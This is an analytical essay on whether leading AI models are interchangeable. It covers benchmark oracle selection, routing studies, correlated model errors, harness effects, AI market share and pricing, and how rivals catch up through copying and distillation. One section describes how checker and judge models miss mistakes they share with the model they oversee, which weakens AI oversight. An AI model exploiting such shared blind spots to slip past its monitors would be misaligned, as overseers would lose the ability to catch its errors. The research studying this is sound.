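We can only estimate *p* from how often a model was right in a few runs, and the model with the best record on a question has often just been lucky. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of getting a question right. Choosing among them doesn't improve the score, which is 50% for any of them. But if each answers once, at least one will almost certainly be right, so oracle selection appears to score 100%. If each answers ten times, the luckiest will be right in about 79% of its runs on average. This is the same winner's curse as in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. The overestimate grows with the number of models and shrinks with the number of runs per model, and in the simplest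 case, quadrupling the runs halves it.

To remove it, Fowler and colleagues fit a curve to the apparent oracle score, which falls as the number of runs rises, and extend the curve to infinitely many runs. They check the result against a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and a topic, and each AI model an aptitude for each topic. The correction lowers the average oracle score only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but it lowers the BigCodeBench score by more than four points. Their simulations suggest that the curve takes a predictable shape only after about 50 runs, so extending it from ten runs is risky.

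These are the corrected results for some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best single model | Oracle selection | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 94.0% | 99.0% | 5.0 | 83% |
| HumanEval-X (C++) | Short programs | 95.1% | 99.3% | 4.2 | 86% |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculations | 70.5% | 86.4% | 15.9 | 54% |
| BigCodeBench | Programs that use many libraries | 35.8% | 49.1% | 13.3 | 21% |
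| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Agents working in a command line | 40.8% | 49.0% | 8.2 | 14% |
| Average of all 16 | | 82.4% | 88.8% | 6.4 | 53.7% |

The 53.7% figure is the average of the error reductions on 16 benchmarks, so benchmarks where scores were already near 100% weigh heavily in it. A four-point gain on HumanEval-X removes most of the remaining errors, while an eight-point gain on Terminal-Bench removes one in seven. The average error rate falls by 36%, from 17.6% to 11.2%. Five of the 16 benchmarks are also the same problems in different programming languages, and counting them as one lowers the 53.7% to 48%.

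The 82.4% baseline already uses the best model for each benchmark, while the best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 69%. If Fowler and colleagues calculated both averages in the same way, choosing a model for each benchmark gains 13 points, and choosing one for each question gains only six more. Some of the 13 points may reflect settings rather than ability. Every model ran on its provider's default settings, and GPT-5.1 averaged 58%, below the much smaller GPT-5-nano at 64%, which suggests that the defaults lowered the larger model's score.

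The oracle score in this study is an upper limit, and it doesn't isolate the gain from choosing between near-equal models. The pool runs from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to small models such as Llama 4 Scout, with overall averages between 35% and 69%. This mix of sizes matters most for the cost finding, that oracle selection could match the best single model's accuracy for 85% less money. Most of that saving presumably comes from sending easy questions to cheap models. The lead authors work at Martian, a company that sells model routing, so they have a commercial interest in large gains.

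The paper's title claims that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure depends on all 21 models answering each question ten times and a free, infallible judge picking out a correct answer if there is one. It therefore compares 210 attempts with a single attempt by the best model. A fair test of mixing models would also give the best model 210 attempts.

### How much a router can get

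A router is a program that sends each question to the model it predicts will answer best. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods. With a pool of 13 flagship models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, enough to raise a score of 70% to about 73%. They could also match GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several routers did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. The commercial router from OpenRouter, which chooses from its own list of models, scored 24.7% lower.

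Li and colleagues also tested routers on 20 small models of similar size, which is closer to the case of near-equal models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| Way of choosing among the 20 small models | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 48.8% |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| The best router | 71.9% |
| The best model for each dataset, known in hindsight | 73.1% |
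| Oracle selection for each question | 91.6% |

The best router achieved about a sixth of the apparent gain from always choosing the right model, and it did no better than a user who knew which model was best at each kind of task. Li and colleagues suspect that routers mostly learn to distinguish broad subjects, such as mathematics and code. A programmer asking about code can make that distinction without a router.

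It is hard to tell how much of the other five sixths is real. Li and colleagues collected only one answer from each model to each question, so their oracle gets credit whenever any of the 20 models answers correctly by luck. Luck can produce a large gap even when the models are interchangeable. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, 2026) trained the same model five times from different random starting points and measured an oracle gap of 0.113 between the five copies, of which sampling noise could explain 0.096. When they built a pool of models with predictable specialities, a router recovered about half the gap.

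A simple way to separate luck from specialisation is to pick the best model for each question on one run and score it on another. *VidRouteBench* (2026) did this for video generators and found that 47% of the gap remained. But its pool included both cheap and expensive settings of the same generators, and some prompts predictably do well on the cheap setting. The same analysis of twelve closed language models on RewardBench, which tests how well models judge answers, found almost no predictable specialisation.

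Better routers might achieve larger gains, but *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that many levelled off at a similar accuracy, far below the oracle. Giving the routers more training data and larger networks for reading the questions, and training those networks further, added only 1.24 points on average. This is probably because a router has to predict whether a model will succeed before any model has attempted the task. Letting several models start on the task would provide more information, but the user would have to pay for the abandoned attempts.

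The gain also depends on how varied the user's work is. In simulations by Fowler and colleagues, oracle selection added least when all the questions were on one topic and most when they were spread evenly across topics. So a company that uses AI for contracts, code and customer letters has more to gain from using several models than a team that only writes software.

### Why good models fail together

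The worked example left open how much the failures of real models overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

*k* = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that score 80% agree by chance on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they fail on the same questions, *k* is 1. If their failures are unrelated, *k* is 0, and if they never fail on the same question, it is −0.25. Goel and colleagues refine the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

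One study sorted 130 models into five groups of similar accuracy and compared each model's mistakes only with those of models from other developers. It found that models in more capable groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by comparing models' wrong answers. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them. Faulty answer keys could explain part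 of this pattern, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 305 multiple-choice questions about a subject where models are still unreliable. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5's answers resembled those of Gemini 3.1 Pro more than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same developer. The ranking of models stayed largely the same across areas of law, so choosing a different model for each area would gain little.

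Manrique and colleagues then took a majority vote of the 15 models, which was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. They attribute the gap to shared errors, though giving weak models an equal vote also lowers the vote's accuracy. Comparing the vote with the models' average score of about 75% gives better evidence of shared errors. If 15 models at that level made unrelated errors, their majority would be right on about 98% of the questions.

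At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues interpret as evidence that the models collectively contain more knowledge than a vote can extract. But 15 people guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an older study, has the same problem. It reports that only 160 of some 12,000 questions, or 1.3%, were missed by all 37 models it tested, yet 37 random guessers would all miss a ten-option question only 2% of the time. On multiple-choice tests with many models, the share of questions that at least one model gets right (the oracle score) is almost meaningless unless it is corrected for guessing.

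### Teams of different models

When one model checks another's work in AI research, it catches fewer mistakes if the two models tend to make the same ones. Suppose a research agent makes a mistake in 10% of its results. A checker that misses 20% of those mistakes leaves errors in 2% of all results. A checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent might miss 60%, which leaves errors in 6%. The two checkers may be equally capable, so an overall score doesn't show which one a developer has.

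Using a checker from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others and found that each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Kim and colleagues also found that a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts the wrong answers it would have given.

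A model can also improve by training on another model's answers. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models scored 75.1% on average before this training and gained 7.4 points, which put them above the smaller models. They gained most on tasks where the larger and smaller models had made different mistakes. If this holds for frontier models, a developer could improve its model using answers from a rival's model that is no better. But the experiment used models with at most nine billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the frontier.

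How useful a mixed team of models would be probably depends on how easily it can check its results. To make a program run faster, several models can each write a version, and the team can time them and keep the fastest. Even a model that is usually worse is worth including, because it occasionally finds something the others missed. But a team choosing which expensive training run to start can't test every option first. It has to rely on votes and judgement, which are least reliable when its members share misconceptions.

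None of these studies tested teams doing research, and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for it. Still, the studies suggest that a company using only its own model loses less diversity than you would expect from the number of rival products, and that it would lose even less if models' mistakes keep becoming more alike.

### The model compared with the harness and the prompt

The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with ARC Prize's standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in context. This 37-point gain is larger than Astra's 32.5-point lead over Claude Opus 5 on the standard harness. These results don't show how much a harness designed for Claude would have helped Claude, so the gap between the two models at their best could be wider or narrower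 than 32.5 points.

The way a user describes a task also matters, but less for some models than for others. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) asked six models to build the same task-management program from a design described in five formats, from plain prose to ready-made code interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results out of ten. Its own average score varied by only 0.17 points between the best and worst formats, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's varied by 2.42. For a weaker model, then, the format could matter more than a switch between the two strongest models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, which were 1.3 points apart.

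These averages are noisy, with only three attempts per model and format. Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.50, 8.75 and 7.25 with the same format, a wider range than the gap between it and GPT-5. A single bad result accounts for much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's sensitivity. When GPT-5 regraded a sample of the programs, Canedo found no sign that the original grader had favoured its own work.

Two of his other results are larger. Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 8.42 to 5.08 when he gave it a list of required features but no design, mostly because it didn't follow a structure it hadn't been given. That 3.34-point drop is larger than the 2.35-point gap between the best and worst of the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest model, built only a third of the program's required functions from a prose description but all of them from code interfaces. No format was best for every model, so a user who switches models may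 have to rewrite the instructions to get the full benefit.

Even a clear gap between two vendors' models can depend partly on the harness. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) tested how well models sort Reddit posts into four mental-health categories. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of anxiety posts a model finds with the share of its anxiety labels that are correct. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806. But Luna's output for 15.1% of the posts wasn't one of the four labels, and Huynh and Pham counted each of these as an error. A harness that rejected invalid labels and prompted the model again might have closed some of the gap. A model with only 110 million parameters, which they trained on the same kind of posts, scored 0.831, higher than Luna.

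## What customers' choices show

Companies spend billions of dollars a month on AI models, and their choices are another test of whether the leading models are interchangeable. If they were, customers would switch to whichever was cheapest, and competition would push prices down to the cost of running the models. If the models differ, the better ones should sell for more, customers should keep particular models for particular kinds of work, and a developer's market share should rise when it releases a better model.

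### Prices

Prices for a fixed level of performance fit the first pattern, while prices for the newest models fit the second. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research company, that the price of processing a given amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

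Few of Anthropic's customers settle for older abilities at a lower price. Models released in the six months to the end of September brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to the prospectus it filed in October before going public (quoted in OnlyCFO, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). Open-weight models trail the frontier by four or five months, so customers are mostly paying for abilities that had no cheap equivalent until very recently, if they have one now. Some of the 80% may reflect default settings rather than choice, if apps move their users to each new model automatically.

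Cheaper models have gained a larger share of usage than of spending. On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, open models processed 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, TechCentral.ie reports. Since Anthropic processed less than half of the text, its customers must have paid, on average, at least about twice as much per unit of text as other companies' customers. These figures come from one vendor, whose users chose a service that makes switching easy.

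Anthropic charges far more than it costs to run its models, so its premium doesn't simply reflect the higher cost of running a better model. OnlyCFO calculates that its gross margin would have been about 55% in the first half of 2026 even if half of its research spending were counted as a direct cost of sales. But the company as a whole roughly breaks even. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), it made an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Economists expect this combination when products differ but rivals keep catching up, because each seller can charge more than its running costs but has to spend most of the difference on the next product.

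Some buyers think the premium isn't worth paying. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-appliance company Mill, told Axios that some open-source models were as good "without the price tag" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). But Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that cheap Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. The analyst Nick Patience argues that open-weight models can limit what everyone else charges without winning much of the market (*Patience on AI*, 2026). If he is right, stable market shares alone don't show that the leading developers face no competition from cheaper models.

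### Revenue and market share

Anthropic's run rate, its recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It passed $30 billion in April 2026, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* discusses a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, which Reuters had attributed to a single unnamed source. Reported quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, supports that figure. The run rate was about $81 billion by 31 October, according to the company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

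OpenAI started with more revenue than Anthropic but grew more slowly. Its finance chief put its revenue run rate at over $20 billion at the end of 2025. For autumn 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives nearly $50 billion, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion. OpenAI's run rate therefore grew to about 2.5 to 3.5 times its earlier level, while Anthropic's grew ninefold.

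Accounting differences can't explain a contrast that large. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) points out that when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue, including the part the cloud company keeps. Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that amount would lower its revenue for the period by about a sixth.

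Most of Anthropic's revenue growth came from existing customers using Claude more. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, so for every $100 that customers spent a year earlier, those same customers now spend about $900 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Total revenue rose about thirteenfold over the same year. If the two figures are comparable, roughly 70% of revenue now comes from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier. Much of the ninefold rise therefore reflects companies giving more work to AI rather than more companies preferring Claude.

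The number of paying businesses is a better measure of preference. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, tracks what share of its business customers pay each AI developer. In October 2025, 14.3% paid Anthropic and 35.8% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI by 34.4% to 32.3%. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) cautions that Ramp's data doesn't measure how much each company spends, and that its customers are mostly American.

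Anthropic gained 20 points in those six months and OpenAI lost less than four, so relatively few businesses can have left one for the other. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found in *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) that 16% of businesses paid both companies, up from 8% a year earlier. Since 19.5% paid Anthropic at the time, more than four in five of its customers were also paying OpenAI. Kharazian suggests that engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, which would be real differentiation, or that companies may be trying out a second supplier before they settle on one.

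Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business adoption during this period despite being more expensive. In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), Kharazian wrote that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching cost almost nothing.

### How often customers switch

Most applications on OpenRouter use only one model in a given month, even though switching should be most common there. The marketplace offers hundreds of models through one standard interface, and *Demand for LLMs* (2025) notes that developers can name a backup for when their first choice is unavailable. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in a month. This fits the small gains that routing studies have found from choosing a model for each question.

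The ranking of the most popular models changes quickly. Only 35% of the ten highest-earning models on OpenRouter are still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten developers. Customers seem to switch to newer models but stay with much the same group of developers. But the developer ranking would be steadier anyway, because fewer developers than models compete for the top ten places.

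*State of AI* (2026), a study with OpenRouter of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), grouped users by the month they first tried a model and tracked how long they stayed. Most soon left, but occasionally a large group of a model's first users stayed for many months, apparently because it was the first to do their particular job well enough at an acceptable price. Some DeepSeek users left and came back two or three months later, which suggests they found the alternatives worse or more expensive.

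Customers can also stay loyal to a model because switching is hard. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists migration costs, familiarity and the testing a company has already done among the factors that affect demand for a model. Opinions differ on how hard switching is. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note from a firm that sells data to investors, says Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is so deeply embedded in customers' development and compliance systems that a better rival model would not displace it. The software developer Trevor Lasn argues in *Anthropic Has No Moat* (2026) that a customer can swap models in an afternoon because its software, instructions and data stay on its own computers.

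An interruption in the summer of 2026 partly supports both of them. Anthropic switched off its top models for everyone after it was ordered to block foreign nationals from using them. Jan Karstens, the technology chief of the automation company Avantra, says in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that teams which had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while the others had to scramble. This is one executive's impression, but it suggests that how hard it is to switch depends heavily on preparation. Contracts are a smaller obstacle. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time, and that five of them supply about a quarter of its revenue.

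### Explaining Anthropic's gains

Wider distribution can't account for most of the acceleration in Anthropic's growth in 2026. Cloud companies can sell Claude to customers they already have, which could raise sales without any advantage in Anthropic's models. But direct sales grew almost as fast as sales through the clouds, which made up 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Distribution may have mattered more before 2026, since the clouds' share was only 11% in 2023.

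*Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* (2026) reports that shortages of computing power had made Anthropic's service worse by the spring, and that Uber had already spent its AI budget for the year on Claude. A shortage can keep prices high even when a product is no better than its rivals, but customers who considered the products equal would have gone to whichever company had spare capacity.

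It is harder to separate the model's effect from that of the coding product built around it. In February 2026, Claude Code's revenue run rate was over $2.5 billion, out of about $14 billion for all of Anthropic, so it directly brought in less than a fifth of revenue. It may also have led companies to buy other Anthropic services. More than half of Anthropic's large customers now use both one of its apps and its platform for building their own software, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. In March 2025, Anthropic's share of businesses on Ramp rose by 3.6 percentage points, its largest monthly gain up to October 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code had just been released together, so the rise could have come from either.

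A release without a new product would be a cleaner test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. Anthropic's share had risen by 2.1 points in October, before the release. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported a rise of 0.8 points in November, and the share rose by 1.6 points in December, 2.8 in January, and an average of more than five a month in February and March. Companies may need a couple of months to test a model and approve the spending, but Anthropic had also released another model by early February, so the data can't show which release mattered.

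Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the ECI that November, but only 4.5% of businesses on Ramp were paying Google in January, a share no higher than in December. Ramp may miss companies that get Gemini as part of Google's office software. Still, a lead in overall score evidently doesn't bring in customers by itself. Anthropic passed OpenAI on Ramp in April, and by the end of that month its best released model was about six ECI points behind OpenAI's. If quality won those customers, it was probably quality at particular work, such as coding, which an overall index can hide.

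Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2026, down from 145% growth in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi blames a rough patch in the practical quality of its models relative to rivals', writing that users disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. But Astra came out only in September, while OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, so price fits the timing at least as well. Such high growth rates are also hard to sustain. In dollars, quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion, not far below the $6.8 billion increase in the previous quarter.

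### Why a small edge can be worth a lot

Even if customers pay more for a model because it is better, the premium doesn't reveal how much better it is. An agent may need to get many steps in a row right to finish a task. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Steps in the task | 99% success per step | 98% success per step |
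|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |

Hardly anyone would notice the difference between these two models on a single question, but the better one succeeds almost three times as often on a task of 100 steps. A customer who can recognise failures and start again needs 2.7 attempts on average with the better model and 7.5 with the other. The weaker model would therefore cost more overall even at half the price, which is what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro relative to Claude Opus 5.5.

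The advantage shrinks if the agent can find and repair its mistakes. If a harness catches nine out of ten errors for both models, their success rates over 100 steps rise to about 90% and 82%, and a customer would have much less reason to pay double. The value of a small edge in reliability therefore also depends on the length of the task and the quality of the checking. A much more capable model may earn nothing if its developer withholds it, and may earn no premium on easy work, because a company that needs its emails sorted gains nothing from a model that can also prove theorems.

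## Why developers stay close, and whether that will last

Even a small lead can earn a developer a premium, so every developer has reason to seek a larger lead. Yet no model has led for much more than three months since GPT-4 lost first place in early 2024.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who shared Sacks's view, explains this on his blog, sriramk, by comparing AI to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in 1954, and five more runners did it in the next two years. Krishnan thinks three things keep AI developers close together: intense competition, a similar pool of ideas, and roughly similar access to money and computing power. His example is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Several other companies soon released their own reasoning models, some of them open-weight.

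Bannister may have shown the other runners that a mile under four minutes was possible, or they may have been close enough to do it anyway. The difference matters for AI because secrecy can stop rivals from following an example but not from reaching the same capabilities on their own. Some evidence suggests that the leading developers do reach them on their own. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public, so rivals had little chance to learn from its answers. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes as similarly capable at carrying out a cyberattack, if slightly worse. Training takes months, so OpenAI must have been well on its way before the announcement.

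Krishnan's point about similar computing power applies to the leaders but not to everyone close behind them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer to make up a tenfold disadvantage. It can invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. For example, a new method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient leaves the gap at tenfold.

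Of the three, only inventing faster could put a poorer developer in front. Limited resources push developers to be efficient, and smaller training runs let them take risks that would be too expensive in a giant one. DeepSeek, for example, developed widely admired techniques for saving memory and training reasoning models. But testing ideas takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI and Google, which have plenty, developed modern language models and reasoning models.

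Some inventions are also worth more to developers with more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computing to do equally well in a small training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. At that rate, the saving grows by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in scale. If two developers both used such an invention and one had ten times the computing power, its effective advantage would rise from tenfold to about 26-fold. However, these runs were tiny, and applying the result to frontier models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

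Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, also found that scale matters most for the best models. They analysed 809 models released up to March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. They estimated that ten times the compute would raise a model's score on MMLU-Pro, their main test, from 50% to about 69%. The best recent model in their sample was GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, so the result may understate how much new training methods have mattered since.

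Developers have been more successful at copying advances than at inventing them. A small academic team built a rival to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team knew only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design. Their system scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, so it fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much.

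Reasoning models spread faster, with several developers following o1 within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch's researchers also heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of the o1 announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model came out five months after that announcement, so if the rumour is true, reproducing the method accounted for only a small part of the delay. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its real lead longer than the gap between the public dates.

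Epoch AI doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so even with copying, they evidently still need to do a lot of research. Richer developers can also learn from poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their models. Researchers move in both directions too. Some have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but richer developers can pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

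Epoch AI finds distillation the most promising of the three. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to train smaller models that Alibaba had developed, with these results:

| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
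| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model is 13 points below R1 on MATH but 51 points below it on AIME. Someone who tested it only on MATH, the easier benchmark, would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it retained.

Evidence from wider sets of tests is thin, but it suggests that distillation can make training several times more efficient. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one of the techniques that made this possible. Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error, so a developer that relies on a rival's outputs still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

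Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold without eliminating it, and that inventing and copying don't clearly favour the disadvantaged side. It doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models closing the gap.

### How fast the cost of catching up falls

A tenfold advantage in computing power sounds insurmountable, but it has bought American developers a lead over Chinese ones of only about seven months, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. One reason is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of *x* every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can match the leader's present model after

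*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln *x* years

The wait is shorter if the follower's own computing power grows. The last column assumes that it triples every year, roughly the growth in research budgets cited earlier:

| Fall in the computing needed, per year | Wait with fixed computing power | Wait if the follower's computing power triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 8 months |
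| 16-fold | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

Published estimates cover this whole range. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and Epoch AI's survey found estimates between 1.1-fold and 300-fold. The survey offers 10-fold as a guess, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. A lag of seven months fits the faster estimates better than the 3-fold one, but total computing budgets are only a rough guide to how much computing a developer puts into its best model.

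The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold figure, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, covers only pretraining and ends in 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to reach a score that someone has already reached. That estimate includes gains from distillation and from knowing that the score is possible, neither of which helps the developer in front. The compute needed to catch up can therefore fall much faster than the frontier advances.

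For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, the MIRI analysis finds the successive models that reached it with record-low training compute and fits a line through them. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. But the results for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, because some lines are fitted to only two or three models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns against extrapolating an annual rate from models released close together. If a model reaches the same score as one released a month earlier with a fifth of the compute, the implied annual fall is 5<sup>12</sup>-fold, or about 244 million-fold.

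In the comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one reader blamed the high figures on two inefficient models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which later developers could easily match with less compute. Removing both lowered the average only from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median unchanged. The reader conceded the point but still thought the method unreliable. He added that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use, so training compute no longer captures all the compute needed to match a rival. Even so, his own forecast for the following year was a fall of about 13-fold.

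Estimates of efficiency gains can vary enormously even within one set of data. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, improvements shared by the whole industry made training 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. But among models from major developers, the least compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold over the same period. Including minor developers raises that to nearly 8,000-fold. The larger figures are based on the most efficient model at each date. Efficiency differs by a factor of about 40 between the better and worse models of a single company, so a developer can't count on making one of the most efficient.

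*Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, and agents), each of which began when a leading developer found something new. In each era, open-weight models matched the first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era, though this trend covers only three eras. By the time an open-weight model matches the era's first closed model, the leaders have usually released something better, so the finding is compatible with the lag of four to seven months that open-weight models have shown since late 2025.

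### When AI does more of the research

AI could help rivals copy faster, but it can't shorten every step equally. Suppose a follower needs four months to work out a leader's new method and three months to train a model with it. If AI makes the first step ten times as fast, the total delay falls only from seven months to about three and a half. If the leader's own research also became ten times as fast, the gap in ability would still widen.

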